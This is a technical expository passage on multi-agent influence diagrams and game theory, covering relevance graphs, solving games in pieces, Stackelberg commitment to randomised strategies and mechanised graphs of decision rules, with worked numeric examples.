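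Koller and Milch prove that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D′, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. If D′ is s-reachable from D, then D relies on D′ in at least one game with the same graph, though perhaps not in the game at hand. In the two-action game with the action unseen, for example, each player's payoff depends on both actions, so each player's decision is s-reachable from the other's. But T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the leader does not rely on the follower. No test that uses only the graph could detect this, because it depends on the particular payoffs.

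### The relevance graph

The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow between two decisions wherever one is relevant to the other. Building it takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of nodes in the diagram.

Authors draw relevance arrows in different directions. In 2001 Koller and Milch drew them from a decision to the decisions it relies on. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, explain that the 2003 paper reversed the arrows so that a decision's parents would be the decisions it depends on, much as in a Bayesian network. Hammond and colleagues went back to the older direction in their 2021 paper but used the newer one in their 2023 paper, which also swaps the two decisions in the phrase "s-reachable from". Liu and colleagues also use the newer direction. The 2003 direction makes it easier to follow which decisions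 depend on which, so every relevance arrow from here on runs from the relevant decision to the one that relies on it.

The tree game then has the arrows Doctor → Patio, Doctor → Poison and Patio → Poison, which form no cycle. The job-market game has the cycle D¹ → D² → D¹.

Simultaneous moves don't always create a cycle. Koller and Milch give an example in which two agents move at the same time but one of them doesn't care what the other does, so there is an arrow in only one direction. There can also be no cycle even when some agents don't see every move. For example, Bob never sees the poisoning, but he sees the sickness, which is the only way the poisoning could affect him.

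*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates these tools for a simpler class of causal models. Fox and colleagues use the same test to decide which arrows to draw in a "mechanised graph", where each decision rule has its own node.

### Solving the game in pieces

If the relevance graph has no cycles, one can solve the decisions one at a time by following the arrows, and each step is a single-agent problem. One starts with a decision that relies on no other, finds its best rule, turns the decision into a chance node with that rule as its table, and moves on to the next decision.

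In an illustrative version of the tree game, the tree falls sick with probability 0.1 if left alone and 0.5 if poisoned. A healthy tree survives the winter, and a sick one dies unless the doctor treats it, which gives it an even chance of surviving. A living tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs him 2. Building the patio gains Alice 6 if the tree dies and loses her 2 if it lives, and the poison costs her 0.5.

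1. **Doctor.** If the tree is sick, calling the doctor gives Bob 5 − 2 = 3, and not calling gives him 0. If it is healthy, he gets 8 by calling and 10 by not calling. So he calls the doctor only to a sick tree, whatever Alice's rules are.
2. **Patio.** Given Bob's rule, a visit means that the tree is sick and has an even chance of dying. Building is then worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = 2 to Alice. If there was no visit, the tree is healthy and building would lose her 2. So she builds only if the doctor came.
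3. **Poison.** Poisoning leads to a visit half the time, so it is worth ½ × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Leaving the tree alone is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. So Alice poisons the tree.

The order of solution is not the order of play. Alice acts first, but one has to work out her first decision last.

If the relevance graph has cycles, some decisions have no such starting point. Koller and Milch then group the decisions into strongly connected components, sets in which following the arrows can lead from any decision to any other. The arrows between components never form a cycle, so the same procedure works with components in place of single decisions. At each step they convert the remaining game into a small game tree and find a Nash equilibrium of it with a standard solver.

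The procedure starts by assigning every decision an arbitrary rule that gives each action positive probability. In the two-action game where the follower sees the leader's action, the procedure solves the follower's decision first, and its rule must be optimal after both T and B because both have positive probability. The solution therefore excludes the follower's empty threat to play L after B, and the leader plays B.

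The result is a Nash equilibrium because each later step changes only rules that the earlier components do not rely on. Koller and Milch prove that if none of the decisions in a set is individually relevant to D, an optimal rule at D stays optimal even when the rules for all of those decisions change together.

The proof also assumes perfect recall. Without it, an agent might gain nothing from changing any one of its rules but gain from changing two together. Milch and Koller illustrate this with a film star who chooses between two restaurants on each of two nights. He wants to avoid a robot fan on the first night and to choose the same restaurant both times, but on the second night he can't remember where he went. Suppose he picks at random each time. He knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't. Using this fact on only one night gains him nothing,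 but using it on both makes his choices match without letting the robot predict them. Milch and Koller show that a weaker condition, sufficient recall, rules out such cases. It requires only that no agent's own decisions form a cycle in the relevance graph, and it also guarantees an equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision.

How much computation the procedure saves depends on the size of the largest component. In the road-building game, each decision relies on the plots across the road and directly to the south, but not on the plot to the north, which the owner can see. Each component is therefore a pair of facing plots, however long the road is, and the procedure solves the pairs from south to north.

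| | 4 landowners | 34 landowners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves in the game tree | 6,561 | 3⁶⁸, or about 2.8 × 10³² |
| Largest component | 2 decisions | 2 decisions |

Even with four landowners and three types of building, a standard solver would need a table with one entry for every combination of deterministic policies, which is 3⁶⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10²⁸, by the paper's formula. (The paper prints 4.7 × 10²⁷, which doesn't match the formula.) Koller and Milch's procedure solved the game with 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes.

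The road example is a favourable case because it splits into smaller components. The job-market game is a single component, so one has to solve the whole game at once. Koller and Milch left open whether one could exploit the structure inside a component.

### Why this is play without commitment

The procedure turns Bob's decision into a chance node before it processes Alice's, just as one would if Bob had committed to a rule. But it selects the rule that is best for Bob with Alice's rules held fixed, and doesn't check whether a different rule would lead Alice to choose differently.

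Suppose instead that Bob can commit to calling the doctor every year, whether or not the tree is sick, and that Alice knows this. She then learns nothing from a visit. If she poisons the tree, it dies with probability ¼, and the patio is worth ¼ × 6 − ¾ × 2 = 0, which doesn't cover the cost of the poison. If she leaves the tree alone, it will almost certainly live, and there is no point in building. So she leaves it alone. Bob's tree survives with probability 0.95, and he gets 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, compared with ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5 under the rule that the procedure finds.

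Bob gains by committing to a rule of sometimes paying a doctor to look at a healthy tree. The procedure discards such a rule at the first step, because 8 is less than 10. The commitment works only because Bob's rule is relevant to Alice's decisions.

Because each agent takes the others' rules as given, even an equilibrium that everyone prefers can be fragile. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, a robot wants only to eat where a film star eats, and the star wants only the best food. The robot knows which restaurant is better, and the star sees where the robot goes. Both do best if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. This is a Nash equilibrium, but if the star will follow anyway, the robot loses nothing by picking a restaurant at random. Milch and Koller's method for simplifying diagrams deletes information that an agent can ignore without loss, so it deletes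 the robot's knowledge of the food. The simplified diagram no longer has this equilibrium. A robot that visibly committed to the better restaurant would give the star a reason to follow.

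## 2004 to 2011: committing to a randomised rule

In the two-action game, the leader gets 2 in the only equilibrium and 3 by committing to B. It can do better by committing to a randomised rule that plays T with probability p and B otherwise. A follower who knows p, but not which action will be played, expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. This is 3.5 at p = 1/2 and 11/3, or about 3.67, at p = 2/3. Above 2/3 the follower switches to L, and the leader expects 1 + p, which is at most 2.

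Part of this gain comes from the follower, which gets 2 if the leader commits to B but only 2/3 if the leader commits to p = 2/3. That is less than the 1 it gets when nobody commits.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that randomising helps only if the follower sees the probabilities and not the result of the draw. In the MAID, D¹ becomes a chance node with the table (p, 1 − p), and there is no edge from D¹ to D². If there were one, the follower would respond to the action itself, and the leader could do no better than playing B for certain.

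Security patrols often fit the version without the edge. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) lists several systems that schedule patrols by computing randomised commitments, starting with one for vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007. Someone who watches the airport for weeks can learn how often each road has a checkpoint, but not which roads will have one tomorrow.

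In some games, visibly committing to a single action harms the leader. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 0. If the leader commits to heads, the follower shows tails and the leader loses 1. Committing to a fair coin toss instead keeps the leader's expected payoff at 0 whatever the follower does.

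Even when committing to a single action helps the leader, committing to a randomised choice usually helps more. If the follower plays R, the leader does better with T than with B, so a leader committed to B can gain by moving a little probability to T, as long as the follower still prefers R. The same reasoning applies to any two-player game without ties. In 2016, *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* proved that if the best of all commitments in such a game is a single action, that action and the follower's best response already form a Nash equilibrium.

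### When the follower is indifferent

At exactly p = 2/3, the follower gets 2/3 from either action. The leader gets 11/3 if the follower plays R, but only 5/3 if it plays L. The leader can avoid relying on how the follower breaks this tie by committing to p = 0.66. R is then worth 0.68 to the follower and L only 0.66, so the follower plays R and the leader gets 3.66. By choosing p just below 2/3, the leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes, but it gets exactly 11/3 only if the follower breaks the tie by playing R.

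A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is an optimal commitment and a best response to it, assuming the follower always breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader instead. The two-action game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium because the leader's payoff rises towards 11/3 as p approaches 2/3 but drops to 5/3 at p = 2/3, so the leader has no optimal commitment.

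Favourable tie-breaking can be derived without assuming the follower's goodwill. In a larger game, the leader first chooses p, and the follower's strategy specifies a response to every possible p. If the follower played L at 2/3 with any positive probability, the leader would have no best choice of p, so there would be no equilibrium. Therefore, in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the larger game, the follower plays R at 2/3 and the leader gets 11/3.

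*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoff is unique in generic two-player games, and that in general the possible payoffs form an interval. For example, suppose the follower always gets the same payoff from L and R, while the leader gets 1 from L and 0 from R. No commitment can give the follower a reason to prefer L, so the leader may get anything from 0 to 1.

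*Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* studies game trees where players make small mistakes. It shows that as the mistakes become rarer, a sequence of strong equilibria may approach a commitment that is not a strong equilibrium of the game without mistakes. The same can happen with weak equilibria. The problem disappears if one accepts every commitment that is optimal for at least one way of breaking ties.

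At p = 2/3, both responses are best responses, so both give a commitment equilibrium under the working definition. Only the equilibrium with R gives the leader the payoff of an optimal commitment.

### What the leader is guaranteed

Von Stengel and Zamir compare the leader's payoff with the payoffs it could get in the simultaneous game, including in correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player its action, and no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

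They proved that in a generic two-player game, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In games with ties, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, and both the lowest and the highest are at least as high with commitment as in the simultaneous game.

The proof is short if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In any correlated equilibrium, each recommendation the follower might receive implies a probability distribution over the leader's actions, and the recommended action is a best response to that distribution. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these recommendations, so at least one of them gives the leader that average or more. By committing to the corresponding distribution, the leader gets at least the correlated equilibrium payoff.

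The mobilisation game gives an example (3 each for peace, 4 and 1 if one country mobilises alone, 0 each for war). In one correlated equilibrium, the mediator picks peace, mobilisation by Country 1 alone or mobilisation by Country 2 alone, each with probability 1/3. Country 1 expects 8/3. If the mediator tells Country 2 to mobilise, Country 1 gets 1. If it tells Country 2 to refrain, Country 1 is equally likely to mobilise or refrain, and gets 3.5 on average. So Country 1 can commit to tossing a fair coin, Country 2 will be willing to refrain, and Country 1 gets 3.5 instead of 8/3. (Committing to mobilise outright would give it 4.)

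Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) report in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. Once the leader commits, the others play a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria even without ties. The leader's best possible payoff is still at least its best Nash payoff, because if the leader commits to its rule from a Nash equilibrium, the others' rules from that equilibrium remain best responses.

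But commitment can also make the worst case worse. Suppose two friends each choose between two cafés and care only about ending up in the same one. A third person gets 1 for being in the same café as at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. If all three choose simultaneously, there are equilibria in which the friends choose the same café and the third person joins them, getting 1. In another equilibrium, each friend picks at random, and the third person meets at least one of them with probability 3/4. If the third person instead visibly commits to a rule first, the friends lose nothing by meeting at whichever café the third person is less likely to visit. The third person then gets at most 1/2 on average, which is less than in any equilibrium without commitment.

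The comparison with correlated equilibria also fails. Let Countries 2 and 3 play the mobilisation game while Country 1, which cannot affect the outcome, gets 1 from peace, −1 from war and 0 if one country mobilises alone. The mediator's distribution above gives Country 1 an expected payoff of 1/3, but every Nash equilibrium gives it 0 because war and peace are equally likely. The proof no longer works because it singles out one recommendation. With two followers, it would have to single out a pair of recommendations, which would tell each follower what the other will do, and one of them might then disobey.

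### One linear program for each response

In larger games, one cannot find the best commitment by inspection. Conitzer and Sandholm published a general method for two players in 2006, which Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, restate. With favourable tie-breaking, we can assume that the follower plays a single action. For each follower action b, the method looks for the leader's best rule among those to which b is a best response:

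maximise Σ p(a) × u¹(a, b)

subject to Σ p(a) × u²(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a) × u²(a, b′) for every other follower action b′

The sums run over the leader's actions a, u¹ and u² are the two players' payoffs, and the probabilities p(a) must be non-negative and add up to 1. The objective and constraints are linear in these probabilities, so each problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. A program has no solution if b is never a best response. The program with the highest value gives the optimal commitment.

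The two-action game needs two programs:

| Follower's action | Leader maximises | Condition | Best p | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 1 + p | p ≥ 2(1 − p), so p ≥ 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 3 + p | 2(1 − p) ≥ p, so p ≤ 2/3 | 2/3 | 11/3 |

The method takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, so commitment makes the problem easier here.

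The same approach works in a MAID if the leader makes only one decision, because expected utilities are then linear in the leader's decision rule. In the game where Alice may poison Bob's tree, with the numbers used earlier, Bob gets 6.5 without commitment and 7.5 if he commits to calling the doctor every year. He could instead commit to calling with probability s if the tree is sick and h if it is healthy. Alice has eight plans, because she chooses whether to poison the tree and whether to build after a visit, after no visit, in both cases or in neither.

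If Alice never poisons the tree, Bob gets 9 + 0.3s − 1.8h. The plan he wants from her is never to poison and never to build, which is worth 0 to her. For this to be a best response, no other plan may give her more than 0, and two of these conditions determine the answer:

- Poisoning the tree and building only after a visit gives Alice s − h − 0.5, so s − h must be at most 0.5.
- Poisoning the tree and building regardless gives her 1.5 − 2s, so s must be at least 0.75.

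Bob's best rule is s = 0.75 and h = 0.25, which gives him 8.775, more than any of the other seven programs. He leaves a quarter of sick trees untreated to keep Alice from learning too much from a visit. His tree is healthy nine years out of ten, so he loses less by skipping some calls to a sick tree than by adding calls to a healthy one. If he skipped more, poisoned trees would die so often that Alice could build without waiting for a sign.

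### Several types, several followers and game trees

The method becomes slow when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs. In a Bayesian game, a chance event determines the follower's type, which the follower knows and the leader does not. Suppose some followers in the two-action game are cautious, meaning they get 2 from (T, L), 1 from (B, R) and 0 otherwise. They play R only if p is at most 1/3. If the leader commits to p = 1/3, it gets 10/3 from every follower. If it commits to p = 2/3, it gets 11/3 from ordinary followers but only 5/3 from cautious ones. When a fraction w of followers are cautious, committing to p = 2/3 yields an average of 11/3 − 2w, which is better only when w is below 1/6.

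Solving such a game with linear programs requires a program for each combination of responses by the different types. Two types with two actions each have four combinations, and ten such types have 1,024. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method. Letchford adds that in many Bayesian cases even finding an approximately optimal commitment is hard.

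Conitzer and Sandholm found that finding the best randomised rule to commit to is also NP-hard in three-player games. If the followers play whichever Nash equilibrium of their remaining game is best for the leader, the leader's problem includes finding that equilibrium, which Conitzer and Korzhyk note is itself NP-hard, even to approximate.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the leader promise payments as well as commit to a rule. In their example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left, Middle or Right:

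| Follower's action | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader wants (Bottom, Left). It commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and to paying the follower 1 if (Bottom, Left) occurs. Each of the follower's actions then has an expected payoff of 2/3. The follower chooses Left, and the leader's expected payoff is 1/3 after the payment. Neither the payment nor the randomised rule alone could give the leader more than 0. With two players, linear programming still finds the optimal commitment in polynomial time, but with several followers the problem is again NP-hard.

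In a game tree, the leader can also commit to randomised threats. In the entry game, an incumbent who commits to fighting with probability 1/2 leaves the entrant with an expected payoff of 0 from entering, the same as from staying out. Any higher probability is enough to keep it out. Letchford and Conitzer (2010), in *Computing optimal strategies to commit to in extensive-form games*, studied how hard it is to find the best such commitment, and Letchford's thesis sorts the cases:

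| Game | Commitment | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree, two players, perfect information, no chance events | randomised | polynomial |
| Tree, any number of players, perfect information, no chance events | deterministic | polynomial |
| Three players | randomised | NP-hard |
| Two players, imperfect information | either | NP-hard |
| Chance events | either | NP-hard |

The first result assumes that committing has no costs or restrictions. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues likewise find that chance events turn a polynomial-time problem into an NP-hard one.

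A simple example suggests why chance events make the leader's problem harder. Suppose a follower will enter into a deal only if it expects to get enough from it, and a chance event then decides which of twenty situations the leader faces. In each situation the leader can make a concession that lowers its own payoff and raises the follower's, by amounts that vary between situations. A leader restricted to deterministic rules must find the set of concessions that gives the follower enough while giving up as little as possible. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Randomising would make this example easy, but problems with chance events remain hard in general. Most MAIDs are among the hard cases in the table, since they contain chance nodes and decisions made with incomplete information. The table also measures difficulty relative to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially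 larger than the MAID.

### Committing to recommendations

Conitzer and Korzhyk avoid the difficulty with several followers by giving the leader the mediator's job. The leader commits to a joint distribution over everyone's actions, draws a combination of actions from it, privately recommends an action to each follower, and plays its own action from the draw. Only the followers must be willing to obey, because the leader is committed. One linear program finds the best such distribution for any number of players, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

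With one follower, this gives the leader no advantage over an ordinary randomised commitment, since the leader can do as well by giving the same recommendation every time. In tests on games with 50 actions per player, solving the single program was still usually faster than solving 50 separate ones, though it seemed to scale less well to larger games.

With two followers, recommendations can help a great deal. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge goes to one of two open places, A or B. A lion goes to A, B or a hiding place, and a photographer goes to A, B or home. The manager gets 2 if the lion is at the same place, 1 if it is at the other open place and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 1 if it avoids people and 0 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out and missing it.

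- **Without commitment, the manager gets 0.** The lion can always hide, so it will not risk meeting anyone. If it were ever in the open, the manager would want to go where it was.
- **By committing to a rule, the manager gets at most 1/2.** It can promise to stay at A, which makes B safe from the manager. But if the lion goes to B more than half the time, the photographer will go there too.
- **With recommendations, the manager gets 1.** It tosses a coin to choose between A and B, sends the lion to the other place and tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, and the photographer would find it only half the time, which is no better than staying at home.

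In a MAID, the recommendations are extra chance nodes with information edges into the followers' decisions, and the leader's commitment sets these nodes' probability tables. Bošanský and colleagues find that recommendations also help with game trees, making two-player games with chance events tractable again if the players have perfect information.

### When the leader does not know the follower's payoffs

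All of these methods assume the followers' payoffs are known, but an airport's security staff rarely know what every possible attacker wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader who knows neither the payoffs of the different types nor how common each type is, and has to learn from repeated play. In each round, the leader commits to a rule and a follower of a randomly drawn type responds. The leader's regret is the total payoff it loses compared with using the optimal commitment in every round.

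If the leader sees only the followers' actions, learning a good commitment can take impractically long. For any learning method, there is a game with only a few actions and types in which the regret reaches the order of 2²ᴸ, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, this is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In the games used for the proof, the useful commitments lie in one tiny region among exponentially many. Every commitment outside that region produces the same responses, so the leader can do little but try one region after another.

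If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the example with cautious followers, the leader would estimate how common they are, locate the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 separately, and discard commitments that are clearly worse than the best. It would then repeat this with half the margin of error. A stage with error ε takes about 1/ε² rounds and loses about ε in each, or 1/ε in total. The last stage, when ε is about 1/√T, accounts for most of the loss.

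The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions, and earlier work had shown that this growth is unavoidable even with a single type. The model also assumes that every follower responds only to the current commitment. An attacker who expects to return might do better by choosing a poor target at first, so that the defender learns the wrong thresholds.

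## 2021 to 2023: decision rules become nodes, and agents commit to their own plans

What a commitment adds depends on which threats an agent would carry out without it. An incumbent, for example, gains nothing by committing to a price war that it would have fought anyway. Subgame perfection identifies these threats in game trees, but MAIDs had no equivalent until 2021, when Hammond and colleagues defined subgames on the graph. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues turned decision rules into nodes of the graph, and Fox and colleagues used those nodes to study agents that commit to their own future choices.

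### Subgames without a tree

A subgame of a MAID is a part of the graph that one can solve without knowing the rules used elsewhere. It starts from a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- If the set contains a decision, it also contains every node whose rule or table could affect the best choice there. Hammond and colleagues find these nodes with Koller and Milch's path test, extended from decisions to chance and utility nodes.
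- If the set contains two nodes, it also contains every node on any directed path between them.

One then fixes the values of the nodes outside the set. Each combination of values that could occur in play gives a separate subgame. A policy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

A MAID can have more subgames than the tree of the same game. Suppose the entrant in the entry game also has a set-up cost that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, and only the entrant knows which. In the tree, entry then leads to two points, one for each cost, and the incumbent cannot tell them apart. A subgame has to start at a single point and cannot separate two points that a player cannot tell apart, so the only subgame is the whole game. The incumbent's threat to fight therefore passes Selten's test. The entrant stays out whatever its cost, and the incumbent gets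 4.

In the MAID, the cost is a chance node with arrows into the entrant's decision and the entrant's payoff. The incumbent sees whether the entrant enters, and its payoff depends only on that and on its own response. No open path leads from the cost to that payoff, so once entry has happened, the incumbent's decision and payoff form their own subgame. In that subgame the incumbent gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, which rules out the threat to fight. The entrant enters for a profit of 1 or 0.5, depending on the cost, and the incumbent gets 2. To get 4, the incumbent would have to commit, as in the original game, but subgame perfection in the tree no longer shows that commitment is needed.

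In the 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues use the same graph for their own example, a job market in which the firm cares whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. They also show that a MAID subgame need not run to the end of the game. If a later decision cannot affect an earlier agent's payoff, the earlier decision can be solved alone. Every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the MAID, so every subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also one of the tree, but the reverse can fail. The 2025 deterrence model in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* uses this refinement.

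In a game tree, a stricter test called trembling-hand perfection also rules out the incumbent's threat. It keeps only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in which every agent makes occasional mistakes. If the entrant sometimes enters by accident, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff.

The stricter test can also matter when there are no empty threats. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, one warehouse robot fulfils orders quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees which and decides whether to patrol for breakages. Their expected payoffs, first robot first, work out as follows:

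| | Second robot patrols | Second robot does not patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In every subgame perfect equilibrium, the second robot patrols only if the first moves quickly. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, so it could choose either. If the second robot makes occasional mistakes, moving quickly is worth slightly more than 2 and moving slowly slightly less, so only the quick equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. The second robot gets 5 in that equilibrium and 6 in the slow one. Committing to a rule would not guarantee it the 6, because its current rule already gives the first robot as little as possible for moving quickly and as much as possible for moving slowly. It would still need the first robot to break the tie in its favour, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

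### Rules as nodes

Koller and Milch tested whether one decision was relevant to another by temporarily giving the first an extra parent that specified its rule. The mechanised graph makes these parents permanent and gives one to every node. A decision gets a rule node, whose value is the decision rule the agent chose. A chance or utility node gets a parameter node, whose value is that node's probability table. Arrows into a rule node show what the agent takes into account when choosing the rule.

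The job-market game has five nodes, so its mechanised graph has ten. The worker's and the firm's rule nodes have arrows to each other, forming a loop, which a mechanised graph allows even though a MAID does not. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the values of the parameter nodes.

The graph alone does not specify how agents choose, so each rule node has a rationality relation that lists the acceptable rules for every combination of values of the node's parents. It is a relation rather than a function because several rules may be equally good. For example, when the firm believes that a worker is hard-working with probability exactly 1/3, any probability of hiring is a best response.

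A rational outcome is a policy profile in which every rule is acceptable given the other rules and the parameters. If acceptable means best response and each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. In the job-market game with p = 1/2, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds:

| Worker attends university | Firm hires graduates | Firm hires non-graduates | Worker's payoff |
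| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | with any probability | always | 5 |
| half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | always | with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| always | always | with probability 3/5 or less | 3.5 |

Other relations give other solution concepts. For example, one relation requires a best response in every subgame, and another accepts any rule within a small amount of the best.

### What a best response depends on

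An arrow into a rule node is needed only if changing the node at its tail can change the set of acceptable rules. For subgame perfection, Koller and Milch's path test, s-reachability, finds the arrows to keep. Hammond and colleagues prove that best responses need a wider test. A rule or table is then also relevant to the rule at D if, given nothing, an open path leads from it to something the agent observes at D. This covers anything that changes how often the agent will face each observation. The two tests give different answers for one arrow in the job-market game:

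| | Relevant to the worker's rule? | Relevant to the firm's rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other agent's rule | yes | yes |
| Probability of being hard-working | for best responses only | yes |
| The agent's own payoffs | yes | yes |
| The other agent's payoffs | no | no |

The worker knows their own temperament, so the best action for a hard worker or a lazy worker does not depend on the probability p. But if p = 1, lazy workers never occur, so a best response can include any instruction for them. If p is below 1, a bad instruction for lazy workers lowers the worker's expected utility. The set of best responses therefore depends on p.

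Koller and Milch's 2001 definition of relevance also counted differences of this kind, but their 2003 definition added a condition to exclude them. The 2001 definition describes what matters for a Nash equilibrium, and the 2003 definition describes what matters for a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The last row of the table is relevant to commitment because a worker who knows the firm's rule has no further use for the firm's payoffs. Without a commitment, the worker would use those payoffs to predict which rule the firm will choose. An agent that knows a leader's commitment can therefore respond correctly without understanding the leader's motives.

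### Changing the game before or after agents choose

The arrows in a MAID must give the right probabilities, but they need not point from causes to effects. For example, a Bayesian network with an arrow from wet streets to rain can correctly predict rain from wet streets, even though hosing down a street would not make it rain. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows remain correct when someone intervenes, whatever policies the agents follow. An intervention either sets a node to a fixed value or replaces its table.

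With strategic agents, the effect of an intervention depends on when they learn of it. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have chosen their rules, so they do not adapt. One solves the game first and then changes it. A pre-policy intervention comes before, and the agents know of it. One changes the game first and then solves it. In the mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention acts on one of the original nodes, while a pre-policy intervention acts on a rule or parameter node, from which its effects can travel to the other agents' rules. (Mishra and colleagues would later treat commitment as an intervention of the second kind.)

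Suppose that someone makes every worker attend university. If the firm hires graduates with probability q, the worker gets 5q − 1.5 on average.

- **After policies are chosen.** The firm keeps its rule from whichever equilibrium the agents were playing. In the last two kinds of equilibrium q is 1, so the worker gets 3.5. In the first kind the firm never expected to meet a graduate and q could be anything, so the worker gets anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues print only the two ends of this range.)
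- **Before policies are chosen.** The firm knows that it will see only graduates, half of them hard-working, so it hires them all. The worker gets 3.5 for certain.

Such a question therefore usually has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. An analyst can ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or look for the best and worst cases.

Setting a rule also differs from observing it. No equilibrium in the table contains the rule of the publicly known university lottery, which gave the worker 4.25, so someone who looked only at equilibria of the original game could not find out what happens when the worker follows that rule. The same is true of many optimal commitments.

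An intervention can also narrow an agent's choice without fixing it. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop insurers charging existing customers a different price from new ones. The insurers know of the ban before they set prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. The ban removes the arrow from a customer's current insurer to each firm's price, but each firm can still choose any single price. This is similar to the restriction on outputs chosen by the leader who can only rule out certain outputs, but here a regulator imposes it.

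It is harder to say what would have happened if an agent had committed, given what it actually did. Hammond and colleagues handle such questions with structural causal games, which move all randomness into separate chance nodes so that luck can be held constant between the actual and the imagined case. But the imagined game may have several equilibria. They take the simplest approach, which is to solve it afresh and ignore which equilibrium the agents were actually playing. They also give a method that keeps every decision rule the intervention could not have affected. Under both methods, a worker who never attends university and gets 5 would have got 3.5 if bound to attend.

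### Forgetful Bob

In all these cases, a commitment works by changing how other agents respond. Fox and colleagues instead consider agents that need to commit in order to coordinate their own decisions.

Forgetful Bob plays matching pennies against Alice, who wins 1 from him if their sides match and loses 1 to him if they differ. He submits his side in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game, when he cannot remember it. If his two choices differ, he forfeits and loses 1 whatever Alice shows.

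Under a behavioural policy, Bob randomises separately at the two moves. If Alice shows heads with probability a, submitting and confirming heads is worth 1 − 2a to Bob, and submitting and confirming tails is worth 2a − 1. One of these is always at least 0, while a forfeit costs him 1, so a best response never risks a forfeit. But if he cannot remember his first move, he can be sure that the second agrees with it only if he doesn't randomise at all, so his best response is always a fixed side. Alice's best response to a fixed side is to match it, and Bob would then do better by switching to the other side. So there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

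Bob can guarantee himself at most −1/2 on average, which he gets by tossing a fair coin at each move and forfeiting half the time. Alice cannot hold him below 0, because whatever she does, one of his two fixed choices is worth at least 0 to him. An equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires the most Bob can guarantee to equal the lowest value Alice can hold him to, so this game has no equilibrium.

A mixed policy solves this problem. Bob tosses a coin once, before he submits anything, to choose between two complete plans, "heads both times" and "tails both times". He never forfeits, and Alice cannot predict him. If she also tosses a coin, neither can gain by changing policy, and both get 0 on average.

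A mixed policy adds a correlation node to the graph, with no parents and an arrow to each of Bob's decisions. Its values are complete plans. It is a decision node because Bob chooses the probabilities of the plans. His rule at each of his two moves is then to follow the plan he has drawn. More generally, the node can select among randomised policies, so that an agent randomises both at the start and at each decision. Fox and colleagues call this a behavioural mixture.

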